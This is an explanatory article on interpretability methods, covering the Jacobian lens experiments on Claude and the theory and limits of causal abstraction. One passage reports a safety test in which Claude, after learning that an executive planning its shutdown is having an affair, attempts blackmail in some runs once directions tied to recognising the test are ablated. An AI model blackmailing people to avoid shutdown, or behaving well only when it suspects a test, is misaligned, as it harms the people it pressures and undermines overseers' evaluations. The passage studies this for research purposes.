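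The researchers also tested whether token directions have a special role in such reports. They took Claude's activations for a concept, subtracted an average over other concepts, and split the result into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. Some of this difference follows from how the components were defined, since the remainder excludes the directions that make the relevant words more likely.

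### A value between the question and the answer

The spider experiment is more informative. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears on the lens's list in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replace the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer becomes "6". The way the lens is constructed doesn't guarantee this result, because the "ant" direction comes from effects on the word "ant", which Claude never outputs here. On 50 two-step questions with random replacements, the predicted answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials for the small model Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

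Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the intermediate swaps don't work just because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8". If they did, both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

Neel Nanda considers a subtler alternative in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might get "French" from "champagne" and, in parallel, "capital city" from the rest of the question. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the sum of these two, the model only has to add them. Swapping France for China would then produce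 "Beijing" even though the model never looks up a country's capital. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because in the middle layers swapping the intermediate concept works much better than swapping the answer.

When Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, they got the opposite result, and swapping the answer was always more effective than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the facts were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. The evidence for a separate intermediate step is therefore stronger for Claude than for Qwen, and researchers need to compare layers as well as make a successful swap to establish that such a step exists.

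Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. The J-space component of these directions accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of their variance, and swapping it produced the predicted answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder produced the predicted answer on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values. Most of the effect on the answer thus passes through the token directions.

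These results support the claim that Claude computes a value for the animal, which a later step uses to find the number of legs. The swap can't show how Claude got from webs to spiders, because it overwrites the result of that step. It also leaves open how Claude gets from "spider" to "8". Claude might look up each animal in something like a table, or it might first classify the spider as an arachnid and the ant as an insect, and then look up the number for the class. Swapping "spider" for "ant" gives "6" either way. Nanda distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related.

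Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens's ranking, 21 reaches the top first, 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching showed that the same depths matter for the answer. This is evidence against Claude looking up the finished sum in a table, and also against it multiplying out the bracket, which would give 8 and 34 on the way to 42 and never 21. So the lens can distinguish some algorithms when their intermediate values differ, but it does not show how Claude adds 4 and 17. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work from the same group in which a model's own account of how it added had little to do with how it got the result.

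Intermediate values can also represent plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" before Claude has begun the second line, which ends in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" makes the second line end in "the morning light". Because "coming" also changes to "morning", the planned word must influence the choice of earlier words. Nanda's group could not reproduce the poetry or arithmetic results in Qwen, though he says this may be because of their own mistakes or a weaker model.

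### One edit and four answers

In the France experiment, Claude answers questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. After the same swap from France to China, its answers are "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic concludes that all four computations use one shared representation, because editing one of several separate copies would have changed at most one answer.

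This inference doesn't account for the averaging. Suppose Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each of the four kinds of question, each in a different place, and each copy sometimes led it to say "France". The averaged "France" direction would then have a component in all four places, so a single swap would edit every copy. The experiment shows that one edit affects the steps behind all four answers. Finding out whether those steps use one shared copy or several would require editing smaller parts of the direction.

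The swap is also less reliable than the example suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best on countries and worst on number words. Success was more likely when the original activation had a high cosine similarity with the direction for the concept. A failure may mean that Claude computes the answer without the J-space, or that the token direction poorly matches the way Claude represents the concept, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

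### What the edits leave unchanged

In the fourth experiment, Claude reads a passage in Spanish that never mentions its language, and the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the accompanying question. Claude then says the passage is in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continues the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still notices when someone inserts a French sentence.

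"Spanish" appears on the lens's list about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that Claude is using it for the task. The swap shows that naming the language depends on this value and that continuing the passage doesn't, at least at the edited positions. It doesn't show what the continuation depends on instead, but Claude may be drawing on the individual words of the Spanish passage, which is still in the prompt.

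In a related task, Claude continues a text with fixed line lengths and breaks the lines in about the right place. This requires some form of character count, yet the lens shows no numbers until Claude is asked how long a line is. Numbers then appear, and Claude answers "46". Replacing the forties with the sixties changes the answer to "65". If Claude has to give only the first letter of the number, the same edit changes "F" to "S". The edit has no effect on where Claude breaks the lines. Anyone making a claim about the algorithm Claude uses to count would therefore have to specify which task the claim covers.

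Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly, by removing the activation's component along the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for tokens Claude was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores for multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Claude became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

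Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. A simpler description also fits most of it. In the tasks Claude can still do after the ablation, it picks an answer from a few options or from the given text, whereas in the others it has to produce its own words. Mathematical word problems count against the simpler description, because Claude did much better after the ablation when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. The researchers take this to mean that writing out the steps replaces the internal store of intermediate results. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition. They have no way to predict which group a new task will fall into.

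The researchers used the same method on a safety test in which Claude handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut Claude down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lens's list includes "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

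The paper concludes that recognising the test is one cause of Claude's good behaviour, though Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the runs with the ablation. Nanda objects that the ablation may have stopped Claude from writing words like "test", which would change what it wrote afterwards. This is a serious possibility because the lens is built in such a way that removing a token's direction tends to make Claude less likely to write that token. The experiment is evidence that these directions affect Claude's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they do so through a silent judgement that Claude is being tested or through Claude writing that judgement down.

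### Does the lens find only what it selects for?

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, makes a more general form of this objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that the lens measures how ready a model is to report something, and that the other properties Gurnee and colleagues found, such as a role in reasoning, naturally accompany that readiness. He objects mainly to their comparison of the J-space with the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness. He argues that if a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, evidence from reports can never count against it.

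This objection to the reasoning experiments holds for the Soccer swap but doesn't explain the others. Claude can have a value ready to report without using it in the task, as it does with "Spanish" while continuing the passage. The way the lens is constructed also doesn't imply that changing an unspoken animal will change a number.

A comparison with the *tuned lens*, an older method that trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's next token, supports the same conclusion. The tuned lens predicts the output better, but the Jacobian lens is better at showing the intermediate concepts. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating the tuned lens's directions. So on these questions, the directions that best predict the output matter less for computing it than the Jacobian lens's directions do.

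Hoel's objection is stronger against the claim that the J-space is a hub from which many parts of the network read. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies token directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones. Butlin and colleagues point out in another invited review that we should expect a method based on effects to find directions with large effects, even if those directions have little else in common.

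Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what the averaging selects. For a direction v of length 1,

|Jv| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small nudge along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). For the unit that raised a logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 3 in the others, ρ_c would be zero. The token directions are mixtures that give more weight to directions for which the product of the three factors is high. We would therefore expect the token directions to grow from layer to layer and persist across the text whether or not the network has a central hub. The formula doesn't contain the variance of the activations, so neither the method nor the importance of what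 it finds implies that the J-space will have a small share of the variance.

Researchers disagree about whether the averaged Jacobian also has a simple statistical meaning. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the best linear map for predicting the average of the current and later final activations from h. Ostrow and colleagues reply that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian.

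For example, the function f(h) = h³ has slope 3h². If h follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is only ever 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has slope 1. That line predicts f exactly from h, but a small change in h changes f by about three times as much as h, as the average slope predicts.

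In the first third of Claude's layers, the lens shows almost nothing that people can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether this is because there is nothing to show yet or because the lens doesn't work there. Yan and colleagues measured the errors of the approximation in Qwen3-8B and found that they were largest in the early layers, which favours the second explanation.

An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that Claude's processing does change at about that depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other.

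The boundaries between blocks of layers may differ between models. When Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the token directions of different layers of Sonnet 4.5, they found an early, a middle and a late block. In Qwen, Nanda's group found less distinct blocks, and the middle one consisted of two or three overlapping bands.

The lens may also have found something other than a variable in Qwen. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", and Nanda's group found them on the lens's list after ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun, but when the group subtracted these tokens' directions, the model wrote about the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda thinks the tokens may stand for a subroutine that works out what kind of text the model is reading. The evidence is preliminary, because simply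 ablating the directions had little effect, and strong steering can damage a model in other ways.

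## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

The spider experiment identified a value that Claude computes, but not how Claude computes it or what it then does with it. *Causal abstraction* is the main attempt to draw conclusions about such steps from interventions. The researcher writes down an algorithm in advance, then checks whether edits to the network have the same effects as the corresponding edits to the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

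### Swapping a value in the middle of a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. On the *base* input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. On the *source* input [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on the base input but gives S the value it has on the source input, so the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

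The researcher then does the same to the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. This is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output. Neither input adds up to the predicted 14, so the network can't pass by giving the ordinary answer to one of them. Algorithms with other intermediate variables lead to different predictions, although they all give the same sums without intervention.

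| Intermediate variable | Value on base | Value on source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| b + c | 8 | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| a + c | 6 | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 9 | 15 | 15 |

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

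IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[net(bᵢ | do(h_Z = h_Z(sᵢ))) = alg(bᵢ | do(Z = Z(sᵢ)))].

Here bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of pair i, Z is the algorithm's variable, and h_Z is the part of the activations that supposedly holds it. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50 per cent.

### What the mapping consists of

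Before making a swap, the researcher has to decide which part of the network corresponds to Z. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) defines this mapping, or alignment, in two parts. The first assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate, non-overlapping set of the network's variables and leaves the rest unassigned. The second gives each set a rule that translates its values into values of the corresponding variable of the algorithm. Every value of that variable must correspond to at least one state of the network.

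In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand in which two units receive the numbers x₁ and x₂ and compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If the numbers are equal, both units are 0, and otherwise one unit is positive. The rule therefore labels the pair of units "same" if both are 0 and "different" if one is positive. The states (2, 0) and (0, 5) both mean "different", so the rule discards, by design, how far apart the numbers are.

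Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate an edit i to the network into an edit to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(network with edit i)) = Run(algorithm with edit ω(i))

for every edit that ω covers. One can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the edit and run the algorithm, and both routes must lead to the same state. Experiments usually check much less than this. They try a sample of edits, use only values that the network takes on real inputs, and compare only the final outputs.

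The definition is also more permissive than it looks. Program 3 from the same-or-different task finds the answer in a table with nine rows and never subtracts anything. But its row number determines a − b, since rows 1, 5 and 9 correspond to a difference of 0, rows 4 and 8 to a difference of 1, and so on. Suppose we translate each row number into its difference and test the algorithm "compute a − b, then answer 'same' if it is 0". On the pair (2, 1) the program is at row 8. Replacing this with row 9, from the pair (2, 2), makes it print "same", which is also the algorithm's answer when the difference is set to 0. The program and the algorithm agree for all 81 combinations of base and source, so the table has an IIA of 100 per cent for subtraction.

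The subtraction happens only in the researcher's rule. The table would do equally well with (a − b)², or any other quantity that distinguishes equal pairs from unequal ones, because a row number identifies the whole input and the rule can compute any of these quantities from the input.

### Looking for variables in rotated coordinates

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to answer "yes" when two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and "no" when only one pair matches. For example, a circle with a star and a square with a moon get "yes" because the objects differ in both pairs. The natural algorithm judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgments. Researchers couldn't find these judgments in separate sets of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the space of activations.

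The three-number sum shows why a rotation can help. Suppose a layer has two units that mix S with c, so that u₁ = 2S + c and u₂ = S − 2c, and the network outputs (3u₁ − u₂)/5, which equals S + c. The activation is (13, −6) on the base input and (24, −3) on the source. Copying the first unit gives an output of 15.6, and copying the second gives 8.4. Neither is 14, because each unit depends on both S and c.

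We can instead patch along the direction (2, 1)/√5. The difference between the two activations is (11, 3), and its dot product with this direction is 25/√5. Adding that multiple of the direction to the base activation gives (13, −6) + (10, 5) = (23, −1), so the output is (69 + 1)/5 = 14. Another direction might also produce 14 for this pair of inputs, but only this one gives the right result for every pair.

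*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which earlier sections described as a way to train a direction, looks for such coordinates automatically. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses, it learns a matrix R with d rows and k columns, where d is the length of the activation and k is the number of dimensions assigned to the variable. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The swap replaces the base activation h_b with

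h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source activation. Training compares the network's output after each swap with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay the same. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs of inputs that they left out of training.

### Rocks, walls and computations

Philosophers discussed the problem of permissive mappings long before researchers began training rotations. On an early view, a physical system performs a computation if we can match its successive states to those of the computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that on this view every ordinary physical object performs every computation of a simple kind. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and we want it to run a program that alternates between A and B. If we define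 A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle argued similarly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

David Chalmers replied that a program also specifies what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. In a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every such computation, he found that requiring the mapping to cover these other cases is not quite enough, because an object containing something like a clock and a dial would still count as implementing any program that takes no input. He therefore also required computational states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the physical parts must match those in the program.

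Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements, since it assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables and uses interventions to test what would have happened otherwise. Whether it is safe from Putnam's argument still depends on which mappings are admissible, although many people expected causal requirements to protect against that argument.

### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

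DAS first recodes a layer's activations with a rotation and then assigns the new coordinates to variables. One could use any other invertible function φ for the recoding. In 2025, Denis Sutter and three co-authors proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, a network implements every algorithm for its task, as long as five assumptions hold:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts and digital images.
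- No two inputs produce exactly the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation makes the network produce it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The paper proves that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding errors. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although in practice nearly all words seem reachable.

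The proof constructs φ layer by layer. For the three-number sum, it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose φ so that each new coordinate identifies the whole input on its own. This is possible because a coordinate can take more values than there are inputs. One can then find S from the first coordinate by looking up which input it stands for and adding a and b.
2. Swap the first coordinate. It now identifies [4, 5, 6], while the others still identify [1, 3, 5]. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can still choose which activation it should stand for.
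3. Work out what the algorithm would output. The combination identifies both inputs, so we know that the answer is 14.
4. Pick an activation that makes the network output 14 and let the combination stand for it. There is always an unused one, because small changes to a suitable activation leave the output the same.

After the swap, the network outputs 14. If the proposed algorithm computed b + c first, we would map the same combination to an activation that makes the network output 12, and the network would pass that test too. The mapping contains the answer to every possible swap, much as Program 3's table contains the answer to every pair. The network contributes little beyond being able to produce each output.

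Chalmers's requirements don't exclude this construction, because different variables have different coordinates and every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. Like Putnam's mapping, the construction works because someone who already knows all the right answers can define the correspondence to fit them.

### Perfect scores for random networks

The theorem proves that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one can be found, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaced the rotation in DAS with a small neural network that is invertible by design. One set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, taken from Makelov and colleagues' experiments, was to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the first or the second name is repeated,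 then outputs the other name.

For untrained models with random weights, the nonlinear mapping reached an IIA of 100 per cent at all four sizes. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, yet an eight-layer mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A linear mapping came close to 100 per cent only for the fully trained model.

The theorem doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the network gives the right answers, and a random model doesn't. Anyone who measured ordinary accuracy along with IIA would also have rejected the claim, because without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its usual wrong answers.

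This check doesn't help with another experiment, which used networks that solved their task and whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. The task was to compute

(p and q) or (q and r),

where p, q and r each state that two parts of the input are equal. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" separately, and then checks whether either is true. The other computes q and "p or r", and then checks whether both are true. The two always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network so that swaps in its second layer matched the first algorithm, and another so that they matched the second.

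| Network trained to use | Mapping | IIA for "p and q", "q and r" | IIA for q, "p or r" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | Linear | Nearly 100% | About 75% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | Nonlinear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| q, "p or r" | Linear | About 65% | Nearly 100% |
| q, "p or r" | Nonlinear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With the linear mapping, IIA correctly identified the algorithm in the layer where the researchers had put it, but with the nonlinear mapping it could barely tell the two apart.

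Not every algorithm passes in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs, the researchers also tested an implausible algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed near 50 per cent even with the nonlinear mapping. The theorem implies that a perfect mapping exists if its assumptions hold, and the researchers found no two inputs with the same activations in over a million samples. The mapping fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million its accuracy did not exceed 55 per cent even on the training data. It was probably too small to express the complicated function in the proof. A low IIA may therefore mean only that the search wasn't powerful enough.

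### Allowing only simple mappings

One response is to allow only linear mappings, which blocks the proof. A rotation can still make each coordinate identify the input, because almost any direction separates a countable set of points. But once we have chosen the rotation, we can no longer choose what the mixed combinations stand for. Each swap produces a particular activation, which determines the network's output. The experiment with known algorithms suggests that this restriction restores much of the test's value.

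The usual justification for allowing only linear mappings is the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store information along directions or in flat subspaces. If it is true, linear mappings can isolate everything a network stores. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that are counterexamples. When these networks memorise a sequence of symbols, the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position, so no linear mapping can isolate what is stored at one position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a variable nonlinearly.

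Without the hypothesis, a failed linear search is hard to interpret. In the network that compares two pairs, the linear mapping's IIA for the two separate judgments fell sharply in the third layer, while the nonlinear mapping's stayed near 100 per cent. The network may have moved the judgments into a nonlinear code that only the nonlinear mapping could read, or it may have stopped keeping them apart, and the mapping reconstructed them from whatever else the layer contained. The dilemma in the paper's title is that we can't tell from the high IIA which explanation is right, because the theorem gives us reason to expect it in either case.

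Linear mappings can also succeed when they shouldn't. In their later work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can connect a direction that separates inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Swapping the property then changes the output, although the network never uses the property to determine the output. Unlike the dormant direction Makelov and colleagues described, the controlling direction can be one the network uses all the time.

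Their main condition is that the groups of inputs are compact and far apart. Suppose inputs with the property score at least δ on the separating direction and the others score at most −δ. Swapping between groups changes this score by at least 2δ. The map has to turn that into a change large enough to push any activation past the point where the output switches. If activations lie at most m from zero on the controlling direction and the output has switched once they are t beyond zero, the required change is m + t, so the map stretches the score by a factor of

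(m + t)/(2δ).

It stretches the differences within a group by the same factor, and these must stay too small to change the output. With δ = 1, m = 3 and t = 1, the factor is 2. If scores within each group vary by at most 0.1, a swap within a group moves the activation by at most 0.2, which does not change the output as long as every activation is more than 0.2 from the switching points. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

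Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose that such a model might keep a "carry the one" variable. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the missing carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation alone couldn't find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could, and swapping the variable it found worked well in several layers.

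Three further observations suggest that Llama doesn't use what was found with the map. First, Sutter and colleagues moved activations around in the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. By contrast, in Pythia-1b, which does perform subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Second, removing both coordinates from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, although other components may have made up for the loss. Third, the same kind of map could connect the carry with changes other than 10, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

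### Requiring the mapping to work on new inputs

The proof's mapping is an enormous table, and people who learn a table from examples can't fill in the rows they haven't seen. It therefore seems reasonable to require that a mapping work on new inputs. This requirement doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof's table covers every input and would pass any such test. But researchers have to learn their mappings from limited data, so the requirement can still exclude the false matches they are likely to find.

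In the experiments with names described above, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tested the mapping on names that weren't in its training data. The researchers could then no longer find an alignment for the random model, even with a 16-layer mapping. The fully trained model still had an IIA of 100 per cent with a nonlinear mapping and a fairly high one with a linear mapping. The mapping for the random model had apparently learned what to do with particular names.

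So the test exposed the random model only when it used new names, not just new sentences. It is hard to know in advance which kind of new input a test needs. In the experiment on p, q and r, the test inputs were newly drawn random numbers, and the nonlinear mapping still passed the test for the wrong algorithm. Parasite features also work on held-out examples, since a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects in one set of sentences usually separates them in another.

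Geiger and colleagues want an algorithmic explanation to generalise more broadly, predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the explanation was wrong or covered only a narrow range of cases. For language models, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others on questions such as whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables the researchers had found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer correctly when a question changed in incidental ways, for instance from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

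Passing this test by accident is harder than getting a high IIA, because the prediction is about ordinary runs of the network, which the mapping can't influence. The test would also distinguish Program 2 from Program 3. Both get all nine pairs right, but subtraction also works for the pair (7, 7), which isn't in the table.

### Tying the mapping to what the network represents

Another proposal admits a mapping only if the parts it picks out represent the algorithm's variables. The philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up the idea as "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for something inside a system to represent a property during a task. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong.

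They test the idea on a circuit that compares two pairs of bits in an odd way. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair is the same. A second part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. Nothing reads D₁. Yet there is a mapping from this circuit to the natural algorithm, whose variables B₁ and B₂ say whether the first and second pairs are the same:

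B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0.

Suppose the two items in each pair are the same, so all four values are 1 and the answer is "yes". If we then swap in B₁ = 0 from an input whose first pair differs, B₂ has to stay at 1. That requires D₁ and D₂ to be equal, so the swap must set both to 0. The answer changes to "no", as it would in the algorithm, but it changes because of D₂, which the mapping altered only to keep B₂ at 1.

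Requiring the mapping to be linear would exclude this case. If we write the values as 1 and −1, B₂ is the product of D₁ and D₂, and no linear map computes a product. The three conditions on representation don't clearly exclude it. Geiger and colleagues argue that the circuit satisfies the first two if the representation can be an operation on the circuit instead of one of its parts. If we read the conditions that generously, the mappings in the theorem satisfy all three, because their coordinates carry information about the input, swapping them changes the answer, and a wrong value produces a wrong answer.

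A stricter reading of "use" would require the information to make a difference on ordinary runs. D₁ fails this test, because holding it at 0 never changes the circuit's answers if we leave D₂ alone. Sutter and colleagues applied nearly the same test when they removed the two coordinates from Llama. The test needs some care, because a variable with a backup would also fail it.

The third condition also means that the algorithm with the highest IIA is not always the best explanation. Suppose a network handles almost every input by judging the two pairs separately, but treats one unequal pair as equal and gets the answer wrong. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. We can say that the network *misrepresents* the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which has a slightly lower IIA.

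Geiger and colleagues don't regard the theorem as fatal. They suggest it could even be good news, because it describes how to control a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever an admissible mapping exists, and to treat the doubts about the odd circuit as doubts about whether the mapping explains anything. They argue that a mapping that predicts new behaviour will probably pick out representations "native to how the system works", which may be a reason to prefer linear mappings. This seems to describe what researchers want, but it doesn't give them an independent way to recognise native representations. Geiger and colleagues also expect the appropriate restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks.

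### A puzzle with a simple mapping

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a failure that involves no complicated mapping. A model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ into an intermediate variable, X₃, and copies X₃ into the output. X₂ has no effect on the output. In the available data, the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

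The proposed algorithm copies its input to an intermediate variable and then to its output. Suppose a researcher wrongly matches the algorithm's input to X₂ and correctly matches the intermediate variable to X₃. On both inputs, the model and the algorithm agree at every step, and setting X₃ to 0 or 1 has the predicted effect. The algorithm therefore qualifies as a causal abstraction, although it traces the output to the wrong variable. On the input (1, 0), it would predict 0, but the model would output 1.

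The post concludes that causal abstraction can match a model's *extensional* properties (which outputs it gives) while getting its *intensional* properties (how it arrives at them) wrong. In the comments, one reader suggests adding an explicit condition to the explanation, such as "valid when X₁ = X₂". The author replies that this would make the predictions correct without making X₂ the cause. Another reader points out that for any finite set of inputs, a second model can be constructed that matches the first on all of them but differs on others, so some assumption about untested inputs is unavoidable.

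The wrong mapping passes the test here because the researcher intervenes only on the intermediate variable, which both explanations share. Restricting the form of the mapping would not help, since this one only reads off single values. Changing X₁ and X₂ separately would show which explanation is right. In a language model, two properties may occur together in every natural text. The researcher would then have to separate them by editing activations, which could trigger pathways that no text would.

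## Can several algorithms fit the same network?

The LessWrong puzzle had only two rival explanations, but a real network may have far more. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data could in principle single out one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They checked every candidate explanation and counted how many incompatible ones had perfect scores.

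### Every explanation of a tiny network

An exhaustive check is possible only in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues trained one with two hidden layers of three units each on the XOR problem, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. They then followed the two strategies researchers generally use. One is to find a circuit that produces the behaviour and interpret its parts. The other is causal abstraction, which starts from a proposed algorithm.

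| Strategy | What counts as a perfect score | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first: find the circuit | It still computes XOR when everything else is gone | 85 circuits |
| Circuit first: interpret it | Every unit gets a logic gate that matches its activations | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Algorithm first | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent | 159 mappings for two algorithms |

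The two algorithms are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They compute different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, the first computes 1 for "A or B" and 0 for "not both", while the second computes 0 for both "A without B" and "B without A". The network had perfect mappings to both algorithms. These mappings used groups of whole units, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on the elaborate recodings in the theorem about unrestricted mappings.

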